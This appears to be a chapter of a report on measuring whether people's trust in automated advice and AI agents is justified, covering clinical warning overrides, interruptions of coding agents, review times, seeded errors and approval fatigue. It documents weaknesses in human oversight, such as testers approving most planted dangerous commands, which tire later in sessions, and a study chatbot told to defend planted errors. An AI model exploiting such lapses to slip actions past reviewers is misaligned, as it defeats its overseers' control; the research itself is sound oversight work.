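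Only 28 of the 382 warnings (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Physicians overrode 355 (92.9%), and 340 of these overrides (96%) were justified, compared with the 93% expected if they had overridden warnings at random. They also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant warnings, more than half.

However, the physicians heeded 13 of the 28 relevant warnings (46%) and at most 14 of the 354 irrelevant ones (4%), so they were not overriding at random. When nearly all warnings are irrelevant, almost anyone's overrides will mostly be right. A high share of correct overrides can therefore hide both the relevant warnings that physicians missed and their ability to tell relevant warnings from irrelevant ones.

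These figures are uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed before discussing their judgements, with a kappa of 0.47 for whether a warning was relevant and 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate. Park and colleagues also chose 20 warnings that physicians often overrode, so the sample doesn't represent all warnings in the department.

Reviewing the records also changed which warnings counted as overridden. The log listed 182 of the 382 warnings as heeded because the physician had changed or deleted the order. But Park and colleagues counted a warning as overridden if the physician prescribed the same drug to the same patient again within 48 hours, so at least 155 of the 182 were overrides. An earlier study at the same hospital that used only the log had reported an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in Park and colleagues' study. Part of the gap comes from the choice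 of warnings and possibly from a change in the hospital's drug database.

A log can also make physicians look more dismissive of warnings than they are. HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a trade article about an older hospital study, reports that physicians initially overrode 400 of 487 warnings (82%). They changed or stopped the drug within 24 hours in 228 of the 487 cases (47%). Reviewers considered 391 of the warnings appropriate, so physicians initially overrode at least 304 appropriate ones. Yet the reviewers found only 82 of the 487 responses inappropriate. For example, a physician might reasonably give a first dose at once and switch drugs the next morning.

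The criterion for a good warning matters as much as the timing. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists rated 82.7% of 647 warnings correct in content. The Seoul test was much harder to pass because a warning also had to suit the patient's condition and help the physician. A warning about two drugs can be pharmacologically correct but useless for a patient who has taken both safely for years.

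### Override rates follow the design and the patients

The override rate depends heavily on how hard a warning is to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that mandatory warnings at a specialist hospital stopped the prescription in 96.9% of cases, ordinary warnings in 54.2% and reminders in 1.0%. The three types covered different problems, so how hard they were to ignore doesn't explain the whole difference. But a hospital that turned its reminders into mandatory warnings would probably see far fewer overrides, even if its physicians' trust didn't change.

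Override rates can also depend on the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Physicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%), and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, but nobody judged whether the overrides were right. Physicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such painkillers before, and about 4% when the patient hadn't. Emergency physicians overrode 4% and rheumatologists 57%, which may be because rheumatologists see more patients who already take these drugs, rather than because they distrust the warning.

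Some high override rates reflect poor warnings, and following more of those warnings would not help patients. Even so, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cautions that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit that extends to important warnings. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that examined harm to patients reported more adverse drug events with inappropriate overrides. Such evidence is still scarce, and only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed patient outcomes.

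### Interrupting an agent

An AI agent that edits files and runs commands may carry out many steps without waiting for approval. Its user then supervises it by interrupting the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%.

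More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps because they have learned when their help is needed. This is plausible, and people can supervise an agent well without approving every command. But the study didn't measure whether the interruptions were right, so they can't be divided into corrective and detrimental ones, as overrides can.

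Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users had enough help to continue alone in 7%, wanted to do the next step themselves in 7%, and changed the requirements in 5%. Many interruptions therefore had nothing to do with catching an error. Anthropic reports these reasons for all users together, so the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could consist of corrections, impatience or changes of plan.

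Longer turns could also produce the rise. If users have the same small chance of interrupting at every action, a turn with more actions is more likely to contain an interruption. About 84% more actions per turn would be enough to raise the interruption rate from 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude took about five actions per prompt for users it rated as novices at their task and 12 for experts. At a constant chance per action, going from five to 12 would raise the interruption rate from 5% to almost 12%. Expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, so this doesn't prove that turn length caused the increase. But the rate per turn could rise even if users became less watchful at each step.

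Harder tasks are another possible cause, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to the February study, which found that people interrupt more on complex tasks. According to the June study, the estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. These figures cover all users, so they don't show how much harder each person's tasks became with experience.

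The data include only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised agents differently from the beginning, and people who gave up early never reached 750 sessions. The data therefore don't show how a typical group of people changed between their first session and their 750th.

The growth in auto-approval is no clearer a sign of trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have needed a while to find the setting they preferred. Repeated prompts also wear down people's attention, as Anthropic has written elsewhere, and some users may have tired of them and switched them off.

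Interruptions also replace refusals. Suppose a new user faces five permission prompts per turn and refuses 3% of them, in line with the approval rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code in August 2026. About 14% of turns would then contain a refusal, in addition to the 5% that the user interrupts. If the user later turned on auto-approval and interrupted 9% of turns, they would stop Claude less often overall. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded more modestly from Anthropic's figures that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

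Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this decrease as progress too. Both interpretations may be correct, since a better agent needs less help and an experienced user may notice more. But if more interventions can indicate good supervision and fewer can indicate a good agent, the count alone is not enough to establish either.

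The June study offers more direct evidence because it looked at how sessions ended. It counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of this, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts, after adjusting for the kind of work and its estimated value.

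These results suggest that people who understand a task are better at steering an agent through it. However, Claude rated each user's expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. A user who made good corrections was therefore more likely to count as an expert, which could account for some of the link between expertise and success. The study also judged whole sessions rather than individual interruptions.

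To find out whether users interrupt at the right times, reviewers would have to examine a random sample of interruptions and judge whether the agent was going wrong each time. They can't always tell, because an interruption can stop the agent before it makes a mistake. They could run the agent from the same point in an isolated copy of the project to see what it might have done, although it may not act as it would have the first time. Reviewers would also need to sample uninterrupted turns to find harmful changes that users failed to stop.

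## Checking and review time

People often check an AI output before they decide whether to accept or override it. A check takes time and may find nothing, so it isn't always worth making. It pays for itself when

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check

Suppose an AI system prepares payments to suppliers and gets 2% of them wrong. Comparing a payment with the invoice catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the company $500. Each check then prevents an average loss of $8 (0.02 × 0.8 × $500), so it is worth making if it takes $6 worth of an employee's time. At an error rate of 1%, the same check would prevent an average loss of only $4, and the employee would be right to skip it. The check breaks even at an error rate of 1.5%.

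*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who can hand tasks to an AI, adds the cost of redoing the work after finding an error. If a correction costs $100, each caught error saves $400 instead of $500. At an error rate of 2%, a check is worth $6.40, barely more than it costs. The model also separates the worker's interests from the institution's. An employee whose manager counts the payments processed, and who never hears about the $500 losses, has little reason to make a check that the company would want.

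An average error rate can hide large differences between outputs. Suppose 20 of every 100 payments go to new suppliers, with an error rate of 6%, and the other 80 go to regular suppliers, with an error rate of 1%. The average is still 2%. The table leaves out the cost of corrections.

| Payments checked | Loss prevented | Cost of checking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen at random | $160 | $120 | $40 |
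| The 20 to new suppliers | $480 | $120 | $360 |
| All 100 | $800 | $600 | $200 |

Checking the 20 payments to new suppliers does more good than checking all 100, because each check on a regular supplier costs $2 more than it saves. Checking 20 payments chosen at random gives only a ninth of the benefit of checking those 20. Which payments an employee checks is therefore stronger evidence of justified trust than how many they check. Employees should check where errors are likely or expensive, and check more often if the system gets worse.

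The rule works only if people have some idea of the error rate. Someone who never checks regular suppliers may not notice when the suppliers' error rate rises from 1% to 3%. An occasional check loses $2 on average but can reveal such a change.

### Checks that leave a trace

Software can record several actions that may be checks:

- opening a source that the AI cites
- reading the original document as well as the AI's summary
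- running tests, or running the code itself
- asking a second question, either of the same AI or of another system

Such a record shows that someone tried to check, but not whether they learned anything. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice false answers from chatbots. It separates scepticism, verification and reliance, because people can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. Its table lists 18 studies, all marked as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two scepticism. When people rely less on wrong answers, researchers often infer that those people checked.

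Blanchard and colleagues also report that people rely less on wrong answers when the AI cites sources, but that explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. A cited source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

Verification requires something other than the output itself, so asking the same AI again does not count. A model that misread a contract may misread it the same way twice, and it can produce made-up reasons for its mistake. If the two answers conflict, the user learns that at least one is wrong, but the user learns little if they agree. A second question can still lead to a real check, such as when the AI names the relevant clause and the user reads it in the contract. Another company's model is more independent, but it may have learned the same error from similar data.

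The same problem affects code. An agent that misunderstood a task can write tests based on the same misunderstanding, so its code passes them. Programmers seem to be aware of this. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners who had reviewed code changes by both people and AI. For AI-written changes, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes, and more often said they would rewrite part of the logic themselves to verify it. These are self-reports, and the practitioners may check less when they are busy.

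Some people also say they don't intend to check. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), Islam, Sami and colleagues let 63 people try a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and stops at several points for human approval. After a short session, 22 of them said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The approval steps give these users a chance to check, but they might click through without checking.

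Browsing records show very little checking of AI summaries in everyday web searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. These adults clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. This figure may miss some checks, because Pew looked only at the next page a person visited and people clicked an ordinary search result in another 8% of visits. Many searches also matter too little for a check to be worth the time. To judge whether people were too trusting, one would need to know how often the summaries were wrong and whether people clicked more when an error could hurt them.

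### Mouse and keyboard logs from 77 people

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people work. The 77 participants came from two universities and had an average age of 22. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses while they used a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend them if anyone objected.

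| Task | Planted errors | Measure of overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | How much worse people did with the AI than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | Share of the errors left in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the errors left in the plan |

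Participants had 15 minutes for each task, and they did the ranking task once with the AI and once without.

Liu and colleagues then cut each recording into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds. They described every action with 37 numbers representing its type, timing and details such as the length of pasted text. A neural network called an autoencoder learned to compress each window into a short code from which it could reconstruct the actions, so windows with similar behaviour received similar codes. A clustering algorithm grouped these codes. The researchers also assigned each window its user's overreliance score for the whole task.

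This produced 154 clusters. The researchers kept 54 in which the scores of the training windows predicted those of the test windows. Eighteen of these had significantly high or low overreliance. The researchers examined typical sequences by hand, compared them with what participants said about their strategies, and described five patterns.

| Pattern | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
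|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without edits | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task at the start | Summary and trip | Did not appear | Scrolled through the task page with occasional pauses |
| Returning to the AI's answer | Ranking | Looked back at it for each item | Read it, then ranked the items alone |
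| Finding and editing text | Summary | Scrolled quickly, then copied or pasted a long passage | Made small changes at precise places |
| Pausing and hesitating | Ranking | Paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote questions to the AI | Did not appear |

Nine participants showed the hesitation pattern. They stopped on the task page, went back to the AI and questioned its ranking, with objections such as "But there is no air on the moon?" Then they adopted the wrong answer. One reported discussing the disagreement with the AI until "it convinced me". A manager who saw only the long pauses and follow-up questions could easily have mistaken them for the most careful participants.

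Liu and colleagues suggest that the nine participants sensed a problem but failed to look for outside evidence. However, the ranking task had to be done from common sense, without outside information, so the nine could only weigh their own judgement against an AI that never changed its position. Their behaviour is good evidence that doubting an answer and asking a second question don't amount to verification, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a reference book.

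The study has other limits. The clusters are exploratory, and the participants were mostly young people doing unfamiliar tasks with little at stake. Neighbouring windows share most of their actions, so the thousands of windows are not independent observations. The overreliance score covers the whole task, so a window with a high score may come from a moment when the person was checking carefully. The copying pattern is also partly built into the measure, because anyone who pastes whole paragraphs of a faulty answer unedited will keep the errors.

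The patterns are also correlations. Someone may copy quickly because time is running out, or skip the instructions because they are bored. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance, though they propose using the patterns to trigger warnings. An employer who used the patterns to rate individual staff would be going far beyond the evidence.

### Checking when the AI starts to mislead

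A stronger test is to make the AI worse and see whether people check more. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, with 917 people in the United States and Britain. Each person answered nine questions about videos, in three rounds of three. Some had only the videos, and others also had an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For one group, the assistant answered helpfully for two rounds and gave plausible false answers in the third.

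The researchers measured how often people asked the AI and then watched the part of the video that contained the answer. With short videos, people did this 7.9% of the time when the AI was helpful and 15.7% when it misled them. With longer videos of one to five minutes, the figures were 9.9% and 13.8%. Some participants evidently noticed that something was wrong and looked for evidence, as people with justified trust should.

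Most did not respond this way. In the misleading round, participants gave 45% of their answers about short videos and 60% of those about long ones without watching the relevant part. Only around 20% of these answers were correct. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether the AI was helpful, misleading or absent. Participants also relied more on the AI as the rounds went on. With short videos, 15% more participants answered from the AI alone in the third round than in the first, and with long ones, 17% more did.

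Skipping the video was less clearly a mistake at the time people chose to do it. While the AI was helpful, participants who didn't watch the relevant part were only 5.3% less accurate than those who did with short videos, and 8.3% less accurate with long ones. Watching took up to five minutes, and a wrong answer had little consequence for participants, so by the cost-of-checking rule, many of them could reasonably have skipped the video. But they had little evidence about the AI's reliability. Even someone who had confirmed all six of its earlier answers couldn't have ruled out a high error rate, since an AI that is wrong a third of the time has a 9% chance of getting six in a row right.

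People who had watched the relevant part were misled much less. On short videos, their accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower than that of people without AI, and on long videos it was 5.1 points lower. This group includes people who watched before asking the AI or never asked it, so the figures don't measure how often people who checked the AI's answer afterwards caught its errors.

In the third round, people with the helpful AI finished the questions on short videos 15.1% faster than people without AI, while those with the misleading AI were 1.5% slower. With long videos, the time saved fell from 37.1% to 24.1%. Møller and colleagues suggest that some participants became suspicious and spent time verifying the answers. The comparison is informative because the groups had similar tasks and the researchers knew when the AI had changed. Someone looking at a single person's review time has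 no similar group to compare it with and doesn't know when the AI changed.

### What a timer records

Review time covers everything a person does between seeing an output and acting on it, including searching and waiting as well as reading and thinking. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an online experiment on AI advice in tutoring, recorded some extreme times because participants had disconnected or done other things before coming back. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), people responded more slowly with an augmented-reality display than with a flat map. They spent part of the extra time finding the options before they could choose between them.

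Software can exclude inactive time, but this may remove the most careful reading. Liu and colleagues' extension recorded users as idle after three seconds without input, so it could not distinguish someone reading a paragraph without touching the mouse from someone who had turned away. Medians reduce the influence of extreme values. In the experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), the mean time for a final decision was 13.2 seconds and the median was 5.9.

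Measured review time also depends on when the timer starts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations appeared word by word and the timer started only when the text was complete. A participant who read along and clicked as soon as the text finished would have a review time near zero despite having read everything. The same can happen at work when an employee reads a draft in a notification before opening it.

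Longer outputs take longer to review. Spillner and colleagues presented the same information about an AI's suggestion in different forms. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long when the AI highlighted the relevant data, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. Review times will rise when a team switches to wordier drafts, even if nobody becomes more careful.

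Expertise can work in the opposite direction. An experienced accountant may immediately spot an impossible tax rate that a beginner misses after three readings. Review times are therefore easier to interpret when the same person reviews outputs of similar length and difficulty. If that person spends longer on the faulty ones, they have probably noticed something, though they may still give in, as the nine hesitant participants did.

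Very short times can be more conclusive. The minimum plausible reading time is

words that the user has to read ÷ fastest plausible reading speed

A short review time can rule out a full reading, but not a quick look at the part most likely to be wrong. Suppose nobody on a team reads faster than 400 words a minute, so a 300-word draft takes at least 45 seconds to read. An employee who sends the draft four seconds after first opening it can't have read all of it. They may still have made a useful check, since four seconds can be enough to compare a refund amount with one they already know.

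A review time above the minimum shows only that a full reading was possible. An employee who opens the draft, answers a phone call and then sends it unread will pass the 45-second test.

### Decision time in experiments

Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. They analysed data from 283 participants. To test attention, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one of the AI's explanations, and 87% of those who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. The researchers had not planned to study reading time, but they found that people across the study spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

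The researchers first thought that hardly anyone had taken the task seriously. But people who decided quickly were not less accurate.

| Time spent on the decision | Right answers before advice | Right answers after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

People took only 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first answer, and agreement is more common in easy cases, so the low accuracy after 20 seconds doesn't mean that thinking did harm. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer matched the AI's.

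Spending less time on answers where the participant and the AI agree also makes sense under the cost-of-checking rule. Participants were right 65.5% of the time alone, and the AI was right about 73% of the time. If the participants' mistakes were independent of the AI's, a shared answer would be right in about 84% of cases, while the AI would be right in only 59% of disagreements. A participant with limited time should concentrate on the disagreements, although they will then tend to miss the errors they share with the AI.

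When people disagreed with the AI, they took longer but still weren't very good at choosing between its answer and their own. They switched to its answer in 48% of cases when it was right and in 34% when it was wrong. With text explanations, which took the longest to read, participants without AI experience switched almost as often to wrong answers (73.3%) as to right ones (76.7%).

Higher stakes can also lengthen decisions without improving them. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of block-shaped creatures. Everyone judged 40 pictures alone and then again with an AI that was right about 28 of them. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and were told the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50 and were told it was life-threatening. The higher-stakes group took longer with the AI's help, but their diagnoses were no more accurate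 and they accepted more of the AI's wrong ones.

Johnson also found that, with low stakes, people who took longer on a decision were more likely to stick to their own earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. One standard deviation of extra time was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a correct answer. With high stakes, this association disappeared. The published estimates for time and for its interaction with stakes almost exactly cancel out, which suggests that extra time made no difference to whether the high-stakes group resisted wrong advice. Johnson nevertheless describes this group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The sample was small, and both groups rated the task as equally important, so it isn't certain that the stakes caused the difference.

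In the experiment with word-by-word explanations, the most persuasive explanations slowed people down, again without changing their overall accuracy. Long decision times can reflect careful checking, confusion, pressure or a persuasive text.

### Review time for AI-written code

Laboratory studies of code review can measure roughly how long people spend actively reviewing. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants averaged between 148 and 166 seconds per task, with no significant difference between three explanation conditions.

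In real projects, researchers usually know only when someone opened a pull request and when someone approved or closed it. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that, by this measure, accepted pull requests from GitHub Copilot took 17.2 hours and accepted human ones took 3.9. Pull requests from OpenAI's Codex were accepted about ten times faster. Neither result shows how long anybody looked at the code. A reviewer may have spent two minutes on a change that waited 17 hours, and a change that closed in a few minutes may have been a one-line fix.

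The differences between agents may come from their tasks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found longer times for Copilot and Claude, and suggests that developers give these agents more complex work. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, points out that the time to the first approval can include work on the code itself, because developers may open a pull request before it is ready for review.

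Waiting time can rise while visible effort falls. Among the 400 repeat reviewers followed by Yu and colleagues, the time before a review rose 3.5-fold as they gained experience, while they wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think the changes spent longer in a queue. If so, a manager can't treat the added waiting time as review time or as evidence that the reviewers had become far more thorough.

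Many agent-written pull requests have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. About 39% had a recorded review, and in 58.8% of those, all the reviewers were AI agents. In such cases, the time to approval includes no recorded human review. But maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so a missing record doesn't prove that no human read it.

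Findings on the trend over time also conflict. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that developers merged agent-written changes several times faster than human-written ones, with less discussion per line. But the share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written changes. Developers seem to have become less willing to merge agents' code unchecked, even though Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers became more lenient.

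Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written changes receive more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. Only this developer examined the result in 40.1% of agent-written changes, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes.

The treatment of risky code is better evidence of selective checking. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), agents' security-related changes waited longer for review than their other changes, with a median difference of 16.1 hours for Devin, 5.5 for Copilot and 3.4 for Claude Code. The security-related changes may have been waiting for a specialist, but they also received more than twice as many formal reviews. This fits the cost-of-checking rule, since a security flaw can be very expensive, though the number of reviews doesn't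 show how many flaws the reviewers found.

Timestamps can't confirm whether a reviewer read the code, so *Who Approved This?* privately asked the startup's two engineers whether they read every changed line, what they checked themselves and what they left to automated tests.

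## Telling confidence from fatigue and convenience

Asking people how they reviewed an output can work in a team of two. In a larger organisation, staff may not want to admit that they approve outputs without reading them, and some won't have noticed that they do it. The organisation can learn more by changing one condition of the work and watching how people respond.

Suppose an insurer's AI system recommends whether to pay small claims, and staff accept 96% of its recommendations. They may have good reason to trust the system, but they may also accept because it is easier than objecting, or because of approval fatigue, where people look less closely at each recommendation as more pile up. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly notes that users of AI agents may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

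### What each explanation predicts

| Change | Justified confidence | Fatigue | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gets worse | Acceptance falls | Acceptance falls early in a session but much less later | Acceptance hardly changes |
| Errors become more costly | People check more, and acceptance falls | People check more early in a session but not later | Little changes unless the reviewer bears the cost |
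| Requests pile up | The catch rate stays level | The catch rate falls, and recovers after a break | The catch rate stays level |
| Rejecting takes more effort, or accepting becomes the default | People still reject serious errors | Little changes | Acceptance rises, even for wrong outputs |

Suppose an update raises the insurer's AI error rate from 4% to 10%. A reviewer who rejects every error and nothing else will go from accepting 96% of outputs to accepting 90%. One who rejects four in every 100 at random will stay at 96%. If reviewers keep working as before,

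fall in acceptance = rise in the AI's error rate × (share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted)

If acceptance falls by three percentage points when the error rate rises by six, the reviewers' acceptance rate is 50 percentage points higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. A larger fall may mean they noticed the change and became stricter. The calculation requires an independent check of the error rate before and after the update, and it assumes the new errors are about as easy to spot as the old ones.

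When errors have worse consequences, people with justified confidence should send back more of the outputs they doubt. Slower review alone doesn't show that their confidence is justified. In Johnson's experiment with an invented disease, people with more at stake took longer but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes several signs of fatigue in people who supervise AI agents. Review times may drop while approval rates stay constant, disagreement with the agent may become rarer, and reviewers may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But people also read faster once they know a task, and a better agent gives them less to disagree with. The share of errors that reviewers catch is stronger evidence, because it should rise with practice and fall with fatigue.

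Even careful reviewers can reasonably skip a check that takes more effort than it is worth. But once a reviewer has found a $500 error, avoiding three extra clicks is a poor reason to accept it. The easiest way to identify acceptance out of convenience is therefore to make outputs harder to reject, but no harder to check, and see whether acceptance rises.

### When rejecting takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 2,784 people in the United States. Participants looked at tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the "AI" answers.

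Each participant checked ten tables. Half only had to flag a wrong answer, while the others also had to type in the correct value. The researchers also varied whether the first three answers were all right or all wrong, and whether participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for being in the most accurate 10%. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong answer.

People who had to type in a correction when they flagged an error flagged fewer answers and accepted more wrong ones, as expected if people accept answers for convenience. But they also flagged fewer right answers by mistake. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to flag errors (p = 0.028), but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. The extra work made people more inclined to accept answers without making their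 decisions worse overall. Some may have left errors unflagged to save effort, while others may have looked for the correct value and found that the AI had already given it.

An organisation could raise its acceptance rate just by adding a compulsory text box to the reject button. Whether this does harm depends on how serious the extra missed errors are compared with the needless objections it prevents. In a company's accounts, two missed errors may matter more than ten needless objections.

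Three wrong answers at the start had no noticeable effect on later decisions. People with justified confidence who noticed the errors should have become more wary. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table separately. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying their best.

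Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about these attitudes. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also objected to more right answers. Those who liked AI accepted more wrong answers. High acceptance can thus come from a favourable opinion that someone held before seeing any outputs, which a break or an easier reject button would not change.

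The result doesn't justify hiring only sceptics as reviewers. Researchers can't randomly assign attitudes, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they work. They may also have benefited from a task in which more than half of the scored answers were wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 70% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. If four in seven answers are wrong, the sceptic makes the right decision 80% of the time and the enthusiast 78%. If only 5% are wrong, the sceptic stays at 80% but the enthusiast rises to 87%.

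### Planting known errors

To test for fatigue, an organisation needs to know what share of errors reviewers catch at different points in a session. It can't measure this well with real errors because nobody knows where they all are. Instead, it can place known errors, called seeded errors, among ordinary outputs.

Seeded errors have to resemble the mistakes the AI really makes. Beck and colleagues modelled theirs on mistakes that a language model had made with such tables. People caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A company that planted only swapped digits would get a misleadingly high catch rate and learn little about how well its reviewers understood the rules.

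The planted errors should also include missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. The insurer could collect real errors from past audits, remove customers' details, and plant the errors in roughly the proportions in which they occurred.

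Software should choose the position of each seeded error at random and record how many outputs the reviewer had seen before it. If a manager plants most errors late in the afternoon, when the hardest claims also arrive, a low catch rate could reflect fatigue or difficult work. Random placement also stops reviewers from learning when to pay attention.

Nobody should be harmed if a reviewer misses a seeded error. The insurer's software could stop every seeded claim after the reviewer's decision and before any payment. It should also leave these claims out of its usual acceptance figures and avoid seeding errors in urgent work, where even the time spent on a fake claim could hurt someone.

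Staff should know beforehand that the company sometimes plants errors, and what it will do with the results. The software can reveal each error immediately after the decision, so nobody wastes time investigating a fictitious claim. Airports already do this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

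Mitchell and colleagues propose a gentler use, in which missed errors trigger a break or a change of task as well as retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could later use the data to judge employees' performance. The monitoring could also become less reliable once reviewers have a target to meet, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, or reject anything doubtful to protect their score. Counting the correct outputs they reject would reveal the second strategy.

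Small samples are another problem. If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 seeded errors, the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 63% to 90%. Splitting the errors between the first and second half of each session leaves only 15 in each half. The reviewer might catch 13 early and 11 late, which looks like fatigue but could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 60%, an organisation needs about 80 seeded errors in each half. It can reach that number by combining results from a whole team, but then it can only measure the team as a whole.

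### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic used a much larger group to test how people respond to Claude Code's permission prompts. According to its August 2026 article, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The software never ran the command shown, even if the tester approved it.

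Only 143 testers refused, catching 13.6% of the dangerous commands (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as we would expect from fatigue. These results are better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate among ordinary users, because the testers approved commands they should have refused.

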